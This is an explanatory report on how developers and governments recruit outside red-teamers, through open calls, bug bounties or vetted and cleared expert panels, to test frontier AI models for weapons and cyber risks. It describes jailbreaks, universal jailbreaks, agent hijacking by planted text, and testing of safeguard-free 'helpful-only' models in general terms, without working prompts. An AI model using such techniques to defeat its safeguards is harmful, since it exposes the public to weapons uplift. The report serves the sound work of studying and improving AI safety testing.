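# Open-call red teaming and vetted expert panels for testing frontier AI models in dangerous domains

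## What red teaming is and how outside testers are chosen

Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or do harm. In artificial intelligence, the system is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and testers try to draw dangerous output from it before malicious users do. For example, a chemist might try to get a chatbot to help with a poison and record its responses. Some testers work for the company that built the model, but developers and governments also bring in outsiders. Some recruit almost anyone through open applications, public contests and cash rewards, while others rely on a few specialists they have vetted.

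The term "red teaming" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop exercise that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, with red as the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to probe the security of classified systems. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI developers for narrowing the idea. Red teams used to question the assumptions behind a plan while it could still change, but most AI red teams look for flaws in a model that already exists. They have a point, but developers and governments now recruit testers for red teaming in this narrower sense. The 2023 US executive order on AI defined it as organised testing for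 flaws and weak points in an AI system, often together with its developers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes that definition in its account of how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, works with outside testers.

### Terms

The tests in this report cover *frontier risk domains*, areas where an advanced model might help cause mass harm, mainly through biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattack. The tests would examine, for example, whether a model could help someone grow a dangerous pathogen, but not whether it favours some job applicants over others, though that is also a serious question.

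A *threat model* is a stated account of who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. One might begin with "a lone attacker with a biology degree, a small budget and no colleagues, who wants to make a toxin". Ahmad and colleagues want organisers to settle the threat model before testing starts by answering the question "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The answer determines what counts as a finding, because a reply that would teach a professional virologist nothing may still matter if the attacker is a student.

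*Uplift* is how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than with ordinary resources such as the internet. In a hypothetical trial, if 20% of novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine and 35% of another group complete it with a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Red teaming alone seldom measures uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears and rarely including a comparison with what motivated people could do by ordinary web search. A report that a model "gave dangerous information" therefore doesn't show whether the information would have helped anybody.

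A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give an answer its safeguards should block. For example, a chatbot might refuse to help with a chemical weapon but comply when the user rewords the request. A *universal jailbreak* is a single method that defeats the safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one does not need to find a new method for each question.

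A *bug bounty* is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), for instance, offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak of the company's Claude models.

An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from spreading true information. A published jailbreak that still works is an example, because an accurate description helps attackers as well as the people repairing the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teaming itself creates such hazards and that organisers have to control who learns what.

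### Capability testing and safeguard testing

People use the phrase "red teaming a model" for two different jobs. *Capability testing* finds out what a model can do, often with its safeguards removed. *Safeguard testing* finds out whether those safeguards can be defeated. The two need different set-ups. When a model with safeguards refuses a dangerous question, the tester learns something about the safeguards but can't tell whether the model could have answered. Removing the safeguards lets her find out, but it doesn't show how hard a real attacker would have to work to get the answer.

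OpenAI has narrowed its use of the term "red teaming." When it recruited testers in 2023, it used "red team" for everything from discovering capabilities to stress-testing protections, and admitted in a footnote that the loose term risked giving false assurance. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserved "red teaming" for work on safeguards and called the capability work expert probing. For expert probing, OpenAI invited a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a *helpful-only* model, one trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. The specialists then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. Their scores are informed guesses about uplift, and nobody in the exercise acted as a novice, with or without the model.

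In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* asked evaluators to state which claim a test supports. For a capability claim, they should give the model the best tools and the largest budget that a capable user would plausibly have. They should also report how many tasks the model refused, since each refusal lowers the score below what the model can do. For a safeguard claim, they should use the strongest attack that the threat model allows, because a test that tries only simple prompts supports a claim only about simple prompts.

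### Levels of access to the model

Developers add protections to a model in stages. They first train a raw text predictor. Further training, called *post-training*, turns it into a usable assistant and usually teaches it to refuse some requests. Developers then put filters and monitors around the model, and after release they detect abuse and close accounts. Ahmad and colleagues describe four points in this process when developers could bring in outside testers, each with its own drawback.

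Testers may get an early snapshot with no mitigations, which lets the developer learn about emerging abilities in time to shape later training. But a model without post-training is awkward to use, may show less than it will eventually be able to do, and is not intended for release. Testers may instead get an unreleased model with partial mitigations, which lets them try its refusals and any abilities post-training has added, although its safety profile still differs from the product's. An unreleased model with both trained refusals and surrounding filters is closer to the product and may lack only the policing of accounts. The deployed product has every safeguard in place, but users already have it too, so attackers may have already found whatever the testers find.

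Testing a version closer to the released product shows more accurately what the public will encounter, but less about what would happen if the protections failed. Helpful-only models don't fit this pattern neatly because they have been post-trained but do not refuse requests, which makes them attractive for capability tests. Some evaluators get more than one version. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received the final version and a "railfree" one, apparently without the usual protections.

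The exact version tested matters as much as the level. OpenAI changed the cyber safeguards of an earlier model, GPT-5.5, after the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way around them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not then properly test the final configuration, so the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the fix worked.

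Testers' access to a model varies in depth as well as in which protections are on. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish black-box access (the tester sends queries and reads the answers), grey-box access (the tester also sees some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word) and white-box access (the tester sees all the internals and can retrain the model). They also count information about the model and time to work on it as part of access. Both can be limited. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests for deceptive behaviour, and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for "appropriate" access without defining it, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. They expect evaluators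 with deeper access to miss fewer dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack, but they think companies can contain that risk with contracts, temporary accounts and audit trails.

### OpenAI's Red Teaming Network

In 2023 OpenAI announced what it described as an open call for a Red Teaming Network. Anyone could apply until 1 December 2023, and applicants needed no experience with AI. OpenAI listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry and cybersecurity to anthropology and child safety. It looked for demonstrated expertise, a commitment to AI safety, freedom from conflicts of interest, fluency in more than one language, and a spread of backgrounds and countries. It would then pick members of the network for particular projects. A member might work as little as five hours in a year and would not see every new model. OpenAI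 paid for project time, required a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), and warned that some work might stay confidential indefinitely.

The Network probably took applications only once, in 2023, as there is no public sign of a second round. Just after the deadline, OpenAI promised applicants an answer by the end of the year and wrote that it "may re-open for future rounds in the near future". OpenAI has since removed that line from the announcement, which now states that applications for "this phase" have closed. In the announcement's FAQ, OpenAI commits only to reconsider opening applications again. The Network still existed in December 2024, when OpenAI listed it among its existing testing arrangements while inviting safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. Since then, OpenAI has taken open applications for narrower programmes, and in July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned its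 bounty for biological jailbreaks into an ongoing private programme with rolling applications.

In a *screened-application programme*, such as OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, anyone may apply but only applicants the organiser approves may take part, and they usually sign a confidentiality agreement. *Open-call recruitment* in the stricter sense invites anyone to take part or apply, with little or no screening for expertise or trustworthiness. A *vetted panel* is a small group of testers whom the organiser has chosen for proven specialist knowledge and screened, sometimes through a government security clearance.

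### Five choices

Even three labels are too few, because "open" and "vetted" each cover five decisions that an organiser can make separately: who may apply, who is accepted, which version of the model testers see, which questions they get, and what they may say afterwards.

OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty is one of the most open programmes. Outsiders can report, for example, that text planted by an attacker hijacks one of OpenAI's agents. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that the behaviour must recur at least half the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, including those in dangerous domains, which worry people most. OpenAI handles biological jailbreaks in private campaigns to which researchers must apply.

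Selection can depend on a tester's expertise, trustworthiness or independence, and a person may have one without the others. Official standards are still forming, and in June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) sought expert advice on how independent outside evaluators of the riskiest models should be and what qualifications they should have. Ahmad and colleagues point out that seeing a model early gives testers with research or business interests an unfair head start.

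The questions that testers get vary just as much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five biosafety questions and asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer all of them. A fixed list makes entries easy to compare but misses dangers the organiser didn't think to ask about. The specialists on OpenAI's biology panel wrote their own scenarios, but even highly regarded testers don't always do so. AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards with malicious queries that OpenAI provided.

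Vetted testers face limits on what they may disclose, as open-call entrants do, so they have less of an advantage here than one might expect. Entrants to Anthropic's bounty may disclose the programme's existence and their participation, but they need permission to disclose a jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. METR worked under an NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's published sample contracts treat the output of unreleased models as confidential and require written approval before publication. Apollo obtained somewhat better terms for a pilot announced in November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). It may publish independent conclusions, and OpenAI agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. OpenAI can still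 limit which supporting evidence becomes public, which makes the conclusions hard for others to check.

| Programme | Who may apply | Who gets in | Version of the model | Questions | What testers may say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (2026) | Anyone | Anyone with a report in scope | Deployed products | Testers' own, within a listed scope; no jailbreaks | The bounty's general rules apply |
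| OpenAI Red Teaming Network (2023) | Anyone, until 1 December 2023 | Experts whom OpenAI selected | New or deployed models, depending on the project | Vary by project | NDA; OpenAI publishes many findings itself |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (2026) | Anyone, at any time | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Free access that mirrors the live model and its filters | A private set of biological questions | That the programme exists and that they take part |
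| OpenAI GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty (2026) | Anyone, until 22 June 2026 | Invited biology red-teamers and approved applicants | GPT-5.5 in one desktop product | Five set questions | Nothing about prompts, answers or findings, under NDA |
| OpenAI expert probing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 (2025) | Nobody; OpenAI invites | A panel of subject specialists | Helpful-only | Specialists' own scenarios | NDA; OpenAI reports the exercise in its own documents |
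| METR evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Nobody; OpenAI and METR agree terms | METR | Final and "railfree" versions, with raw reasoning | METR's own suite of software tasks | A public report, after OpenAI's approval |

Most entries in the table's last column include confidentiality, however the testers were chosen. Access to the model depends more on how testers are chosen. People who apply to a bounty attack the product with its safeguards in place, while the versions without safeguards in the table went to people whom OpenAI had approached or negotiated with. The Network is a partial exception, since its members could end up testing models that OpenAI had not released.

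Developers seldom give a large crowd their most dangerous version of a model, so an organiser who wants more testers usually has to give each of them less access. Supporters of open recruitment worry about flaws that a small panel wouldn't think to look for, while supporters of vetted panels worry that a crowd will fail to recognise a dangerous answer, or that someone in it will recognise one and keep it for themselves. An organiser that can extend only limited trust has to choose between admitting more testers and giving more access to the few it already knows.

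## The case for recruiting testers openly

People who want to admit more testers usually argue first that a small group's knowledge is limited. "We can't rely on a small group that lacks the context of our lives," said Austin Carson, founder of the American non-profit SeedAI, in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, a press release for a public red-teaming event that SeedAI helped run in 2023. Carson reasons that a language model's answers depend on how people speak to it, which varies widely. Testers who share a language, a profession and habits tend to try the same things and get the same answers.

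Some of the best evidence for this claim comes from testing in different languages. In January 2026 more than 80 testers from 14 Asia-Pacific countries tried to make seven AI applications leak data, once in English and once in a language of their own region. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), from the Singapore government agency that ran the exercise, compares four types of attack. Two worked clearly better in the regional languages, and one of these succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 22% in English. A third worked about equally well in both, and the fourth worked better in English. Vietnamese testers found a weakness that let them finish the easy challenges within half an hour, but the same approach worked much less well on systems in other languages, such as Malay. An English-speaking panel would probably have missed much of this. But IMDA recruited its testers by invitation, with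 a partner institute in each country nominating five people, so an organiser can cover many languages without an open call.

Supporters also argue that outsiders look where insiders don't think to look, and they can point to software security as an example. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in 64 countries for 2,531 reports of flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). Microsoft's own security staff had presumably missed most of those flaws. The comparison has a weakness, though, because someone who reports a software flaw can usually demonstrate it in a way the company can repeat, while a tester who reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice about a toxin can't safely demonstrate that the advice works.

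Open entry may also make results easier to believe. When a developer picks the testers, sets the questions and reports the answers, everyone else has to take its word. The organisers of the 2023 event objected to this in a transparency report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). They said that AI companies test behind closed doors and so define for themselves what counts as verification, though they accepted that security sometimes requires closed testing. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI credit independent experts with reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". But a tester can be independent without coming through an open call, and a member of the public under an NDA is no freer to speak than a specialist under one. Some supporters add that people who live with AI have a right to help test it, an argument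 about legitimacy that doesn't depend on how many flaws they find.

### What numbers can and cannot do

The argument for a large crowd rests on a simple piece of probability. Suppose a model has one particular flaw, and each tester has the same chance *p* of finding it, whatever the others do. One tester misses it with probability 1 − *p*. Two testers both miss it with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*), and *n* testers all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

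1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If ten specialists each have an independent 10% chance of finding a flaw, the panel finds it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). If 1,000 amateurs are each twenty times less likely to find it, with a 0.5% chance, the crowd finds it about 99.3% of the time (1 − 0.995^1000). It would take 211 of these amateurs to match the ten specialists.

These values of *p* are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If an amateur's chance is one in a million, 1,000 amateurs find the flaw about 0.1% of the time. If it is zero, the formula gives zero for a crowd of any size. *p* can be zero for several reasons. A tester who doesn't know that a certain laboratory step is difficult won't think to ask a model for help with it. A tester limited to the finished product can't see abilities that its safeguards hide. A tester also has to notice the flaw after triggering it. If one amateur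 in twenty gets a dangerous answer, and one in ten of those realises that it is dangerous, *p* is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. If none of them realises, *p* is zero, unless somebody better informed reads the transcripts afterwards.

The formula also assumes that testers succeed or fail independently, which real testers seldom do. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the whole crowd shares a blind spot, perhaps because everyone learned from the same online forum and nobody tries the approach that would expose the flaw. In the other 60% of cases the crowd finds the flaw 99.3% of the time, so its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.993, or about 60%. That is lower than the ten specialists' 65%, and adding another million amateurs from the same forum would not raise it above 60%. Specialists can share a blind spot too, and the same 40% risk would reduce the panel's chance from 65% to 39%. Supporters of open recruitment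 therefore care about the variety of testers as well as their number.

### Hong and Page on diverse problem solvers

The best-known argument that variety can outweigh skill comes from a computer experiment. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. They then had simple search programs, called agents, look for high values. Each agent had three numbers that set how far ahead it looked. An agent with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 looked one place ahead, then four, then eleven, moved whenever it saw a higher value, and stopped when none of the three places was an improvement.

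Hong and Page ranked every possible agent by the average value at which it stopped, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Team members worked in relay, each starting where the previous one got stuck, until none could find a higher value. When the agents' numbers ran up to 12, the best agents averaged 92.56 over 50 trials and the random ones 94.53. When the numbers ran up to 20, which allows 6,840 different agents, the scores were 93.52 and 96.08. Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability." They explained that a team gets stuck only where every member is stuck, and the best agents resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places.

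However, the agents differed little in ability. In a run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best agent scored 87.3 on its own and the worst 84.3. A virologist and a passer-by differ much more in their ability to answer a question about viruses, so the experiment offers little guidance on choosing between them.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the result. It assumes, among other things, that wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best point, some other agent in the population can find an improvement. The equivalent assumption for red teaming would be that, for every flaw, somebody in the pool can find it. This rules out the case where *p* is zero for everyone, which should worry an organiser thinking of filling a biology test with amateurs.

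Ten years later, Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, criticized both the theorem and the experiment in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed with a counterexample of four points and three agents that the theorem is false as stated. Requiring that no two points have the same value repairs it, but she argued that what remains is trivial. The assumptions already guarantee that the whole population working together always reaches the best point, that the best agent alone sometimes fails, and that many copies of the best agent do no better than one. The theorem then compares a team that contains everybody with a team of copies of the best agent.

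Thompson's example has six agents, one for each face of a die. Rolling the die fifty times gives a random team that almost certainly includes all six. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the fifty best results almost certainly gives fifty copies of the same agent. The random team performs better, but a recruiter cannot choose fifty copies of one applicant.

Thompson also reran the computer experiment and got the same result as Hong and Page. But when she built the most diverse teams possible by Hong and Page's measure, every one did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the random teams did well because of their randomness, which computer scientists have long known can improve an algorithm. She also concluded that the experiment has no bearing on real people.

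Her objection to the theorem seems decisive, and later work gives little support for applying the model to hiring. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), another critic chose different premises and proved a theorem in which ability trumps diversity. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that models of this kind give no reliable evidence of when. In real groups, ability has tended to matter more than diversity on hard technical or mathematical problems, according to the review of earlier studies in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, and many questions about biological weapons are of that kind.

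One part of Hong and Page's reasoning still holds because it doesn't depend on a theorem: a group misses only what all its members miss. Thompson herself finds it unsurprising that a mixed group beats copies of its best member. This is a good reason to add unusual people to a panel of specialists, but not to replace the specialists. If the ten specialists and 1,000 amateurs from the earlier example searched independently for the same flaw, they would all miss it only about 0.2% of the time.

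### Solvers from distant fields

The company InnoCentive publishes scientific problems on behalf of firms and awards prizes for solutions. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems, which came from 26 firms in 10 countries and went out to a network of up to 80,000 scientists. The firms' own researchers had worked on them for a long time without success. Reviewers judged the entries without knowing who had sent them. In an earlier paper on the same problems, Lakhani (2006) reported that 49 of the 166 (29.5%) were solved.

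Jeppesen and Lakhani studied who won, using data on more than 12,000 scientists who had shown interest in a problem. They also surveyed those who submitted solutions about their expertise. The further a problem lay from a solver's own field, the more likely the solver was to win. Women also did better than men, and Jeppesen and Lakhani read this as another advantage of standing outside the scientific establishment. In one example they give, a physicist solved a firm's intractable chemical engineering problem by treating it as a problem in electromagnetism.

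For the firm's chemists, *p* had been close to zero, and more chemists of the same kind would have made little difference. Supporters of open recruitment hope for exactly this from an open call, and the study is the best evidence they have. Its most important limit is that firms published only problems their insiders had already failed to solve, so the sample leaves out all the problems that insiders solved. The study therefore shows that outsiders can help when insiders are stuck, but not that they do better in general.

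The winners in Jeppesen and Lakhani's study were also scientists, though from fields distant from the problem, so they resemble a physicist on a biology panel more than a member of the public. The problems had clear criteria for success, which Jeppesen and Lakhani treat as a condition for this kind of search. A contest to jailbreak a model on a fixed list of questions may meet that condition, but an open-ended search for dangerous abilities doesn't, because somebody has to decide whether each answer is dangerous. A firm that wants outside help must also describe its problem to strangers, which carries little risk for a difficult chemical reaction but great risk for a route to a weapon.

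### The public exercise at DEF CON in 2023

The largest early attempt to recruit AI testers openly took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. SeedAI ran it with the AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that assesses AI systems. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied the models. About 2,500 people queued on the first day. Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops to complete as many of the 21 challenges as they could.

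The organisers also brought in people who don't usually attend hacker conferences. SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states, and Black Tech Street led a group of more than 60 Black and Brown residents of Greenwood, a historic district of Tulsa. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants, who exchanged 164,208 messages with the models in 17,469 conversations over two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 conversations as successes, and graders accepted 2,702.

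The challenges were based on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles meant to protect the American public. The transparency report sorted them into factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity. Participants tried to make a model get a sum wrong, invent a mountain range, defame a person with a Wikipedia page, misstate citizens' rights or describe one group of people as less valuable than another.

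None of the 21 challenges concerned biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The closest to cyberattack had participants talk a model into revealing a hidden credit card number or making them an administrator at an imaginary company. These challenges showed whether a person could fool a model, but not whether a model could help someone break into a real network.

The harms also differed in how easily people could confirm them. For several challenges, the rules required that Wikipedia be enough to show the statement was false. Nobody could use an encyclopedia to check whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. The organisers could use 2,244 testers partly because they chose harms that ordinary people can recognise, and the result doesn't carry over to harms that take expertise to recognise.

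Among the harms it covered, the exercise did find a problem that a small panel might have missed. According to the transparency report, people talk to chatbots much as they talk to other people, sharing preferences and personal details, so a user can innocently steer a model into a false answer that they want to hear. Showing this requires ordinary users behaving as they normally do. The report also recommended large-scale data for identifying systemic harms as opposed to unlikely ones. Help with a weapon of mass destruction is an unlikely harm, so these findings give little support for using crowds in frontier risk domains.

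In the same month as the event, Mislove (2023) wrote for the White House science office, in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, that it had already shown external red teaming to be effective at identifying new risks, while noting that the results were still being analyzed. The companies helped design the challenges, and staff from Cohere and Google, whose models the public had tested, helped write the transparency report, which describes its analysis as independent. Outsiders have some means of checking that analysis because Humane Intelligence made the conversations available to researchers, and this probably did more for the exercise's credibility than open recruitment did.

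The people who did best were skilled. The 2023 winner, a Stanford computer science student focusing on AI, had 21 accepted submissions, while the average participant had about 1.2. In 2024 the AI Village asked entrants to look for flaws missing from the developer's own description of a model. That year's prize for the best single submission went to a research fellow at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, who wrote about it in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. So an open call may work partly by attracting skilled people whom the organiser didn't know to invite, in which case the size of the crowd matters less than who is in it. Later contests, on the company Gray Swan's Arena platform and in Anthropic's public demo of its safeguards, gave crowds tasks closer to the dangerous domains.

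### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

In July 2026 Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which it justified with many of the arguments for open recruitment, though the programme stops short of that. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, Microsoft's announcement, argues that finding the most serious failures often takes specialist knowledge, other languages or regional understanding, and that no internal team has enough of these. It also points to software security, where independent researchers "routinely identify risks that vendors alone would not find".

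EXTRA has two parts. In the first, Microsoft gave money to 18 university laboratories on six continents, with no conditions on what they study. Emily Tseng's laboratory at the University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and NYU's Alignment Research Group received the same amount (NYU, 2026). If all 18 received that much, the total was $450,000, compared with the $20 million that Microsoft paid in software bounties over the preceding year. The gifts leave researchers free to pursue questions that Microsoft wouldn't have asked, which is much of what supporters of outside testing want, but they don't commit anyone to testing a Microsoft model.

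The second part does involve direct testing, and for that Microsoft is recruiting researchers, practitioners and regional experts who know a type of attack, language, culture or technical field that its own staff may not fully cover. Members of the public without such expertise can still report software flaws to Microsoft for a reward, but EXTRA was not set up to recruit them.

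## The case for small panels of vetted specialists

Supporters of vetted panels argue that models often have flaws in the frontier risk domains that nobody in a crowd can find. A layperson testing a chatbot on biological weapons will probably ask it how to make one, and will learn little from a refusal or a textbook summary. A specialist knows where real attempts tend to fail and can ask about that.

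Specialists can also judge whether an answer is correct and how much it would help an attacker. Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so amateurs can overrate or underrate what they find. They may report a frightening paragraph that is available in any library, and overlook a dull correction that would save an attacker months. Specialists who read the open-call transcripts afterwards would catch some of these mistakes, but the transcripts wouldn't show how the model would have answered questions that nobody asked.

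Supporters also argue that small panels reduce the risk of giving people access to the model. Capability testing often needs a model without safeguards, and anyone who receives one might misuse it or let somebody else in. If each tester had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 1% among ten testers and about 63% among 1,000, by the same formula that gives a crowd's chance of finding a flaw. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and nobody knows how far screening lowers the real one, but for equally trustworthy people the risk grows with the number admitted.

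Vetting is also sometimes a legal requirement. In the United States, some knowledge about nuclear weapons may be shared only with people the government has investigated, so an open call cannot properly test a model on that knowledge, however many people answer.

Specialists may also matter more as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues expect that as models reason better about advanced subjects, people will need to know more to judge how risky an answer is. They also expect testers to need more effort to break through better safeguards. But they list the rising need for knowledge as a limitation of red teaming, and it is a problem for panels too. If it continues, fewer people will have the required knowledge each year, and some answers may eventually be beyond anyone the organiser can find. The biodefence experts Anthropic consulted about its newest model in March 2025 already reached mixed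 conclusions, though some saw improvements in the model's knowledge of certain aspects of making a weapon.

### How a panel exercise runs

A panel starts by agreeing on a threat model. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes specialists and the company deciding together what information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers must be to pose a risk. Accuracy and frequency matter because an attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information, which one harmful-sounding reply seldom provides.

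If a task has ten steps and the attacker can't tell good advice from bad, a model that is right 80% of the time at each step gets all ten right about 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 95% per step, it gets all ten right about 60% of the time. A panel that looked only at single answers might call the change from 80% to 95% a small improvement. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the attacker gets one try. Someone who can spot a mistake and ask again will do better, so the panel has to decide how much knowledge to assume the attacker has before it can interpret the scores.

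According to Ahmad and colleagues, a developer's staff usually choose the first areas to test because they have seen early results, and outside experts then narrow or widen the list. The organiser may let testers explore freely or may fix their topics and report format.

Questioning the model takes the most time. Specialists in a weapons field may not know how to get the best answers from a language model, so they work with people who do. Anthropic advised in 2023 that the two groups together should spend more than 100 hours on a domain. They may spend some of that time on jailbreaks if the model still refuses questions. OpenAI has sometimes given testers an interface that shows several answers to the same prompt side by side, which helps them spot correct answers that the model gives only occasionally.

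The specialists judge how much each answer adds to what is already public. A correct answer that repeats a standard textbook adds little, but one that combines scattered findings and corrects an error in them may add a lot, even if every fact in it was public. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking whether the model changes the speed, accuracy or cost of the work, or the expertise it requires. Testers usually record the prompt and the answer, assign a risk level and explain how they chose it.

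Finally, the results go to the people who decide whether and how to release the model. They may strengthen the safeguards, or write a new rule if company policy doesn't cover what the panel saw. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections that it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use weapons of mass destruction. The company cited the model's better scores on related tasks and reports from some outside red-teamers that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. It also acknowledged that such evaluations are inherently difficult.

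### Anthropic's biosecurity panel

Anthropic's 2023 red-teaming project on biological risks is a good early example. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, who questioned its model about subjects such as designing and acquiring biological weapons. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic ran on its public products. They also learned to jailbreak the model, so it presumably still refused some requests.

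The experts found that the model could sometimes produce accurate, detailed and useful knowledge at an expert level. This was infrequent in most but not all of the areas they studied, and there were signs that larger models were more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without mitigations could help a malicious person work faster than with internet access alone, and could make some otherwise impossible tasks possible. It judged both effects likely to be small at the time but growing fairly fast, and expected serious risk within two to three years.

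These conclusions are hard to check. Anthropic considered the details highly sensitive and did not publish the tasks, the scores or the number of experts. It also reported no comparison with a group using a search engine, so the claim about speed rested on expert judgement. It named that comparison as an important experiment to run repeatedly in future.

The project led Anthropic to add two safeguards to its public model. Changes to training reduced harmful outputs by helping the model distinguish harmful from harmless biology, and filters made it harder to collect the long chain of expert-level answers that an attacker would need. Anthropic also worked with the experts to turn some of their knowledge into repeatable quantitative tests.

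Anthropic has since used expert panels alongside other evidence. By March 2025 it was also running small controlled studies with novices, and by that September it was giving the British and American government institutes continuing access to its systems at several stages of development, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Since 2026 its open-application bounty has paid approved outsiders to attack the finished biological safeguards. Anthropic now recruits differently for different jobs, which gives some support to both sides of the argument.

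### Why nuclear testing needs cleared staff

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 creates a category of secret called Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page defines it as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Restricted Data is instead secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a student working alone from public sources.

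The U.S. Code's *Security restrictions* requires contractors to agree in writing not to let anyone see Restricted Data until federal investigators have reported on that person's "character, associations, and loyalty". *Background investigations of certain personnel at Department of Energy facilities*, which Congress added to the Code in December 2025, requires investigations of staff who work around such data at nuclear weapons laboratories and production plants. Under *Communication of Restricted Data*, the maximum penalty is life in prison for passing the data on with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and ten years for passing it on with reason to believe it will be used in those ways.

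An uncleared physicist who asks a chatbot about weapon design and gets a detailed reply may not be able to judge whether it is right. A colleague with clearance could, but would probably reveal a secret by telling her. Testing the most sensitive questions therefore requires testers with clearance, a secure place to work, and a copy of the model there.

Anthropic arranged for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, to test whether its models would share sensitive nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before. It did not disclose the pilot's findings.

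The partners still had to turn secret findings into a safeguard that a private company could run. After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, and Anthropic used it to build a *classifier*, a program that sorts conversations into categories.

 

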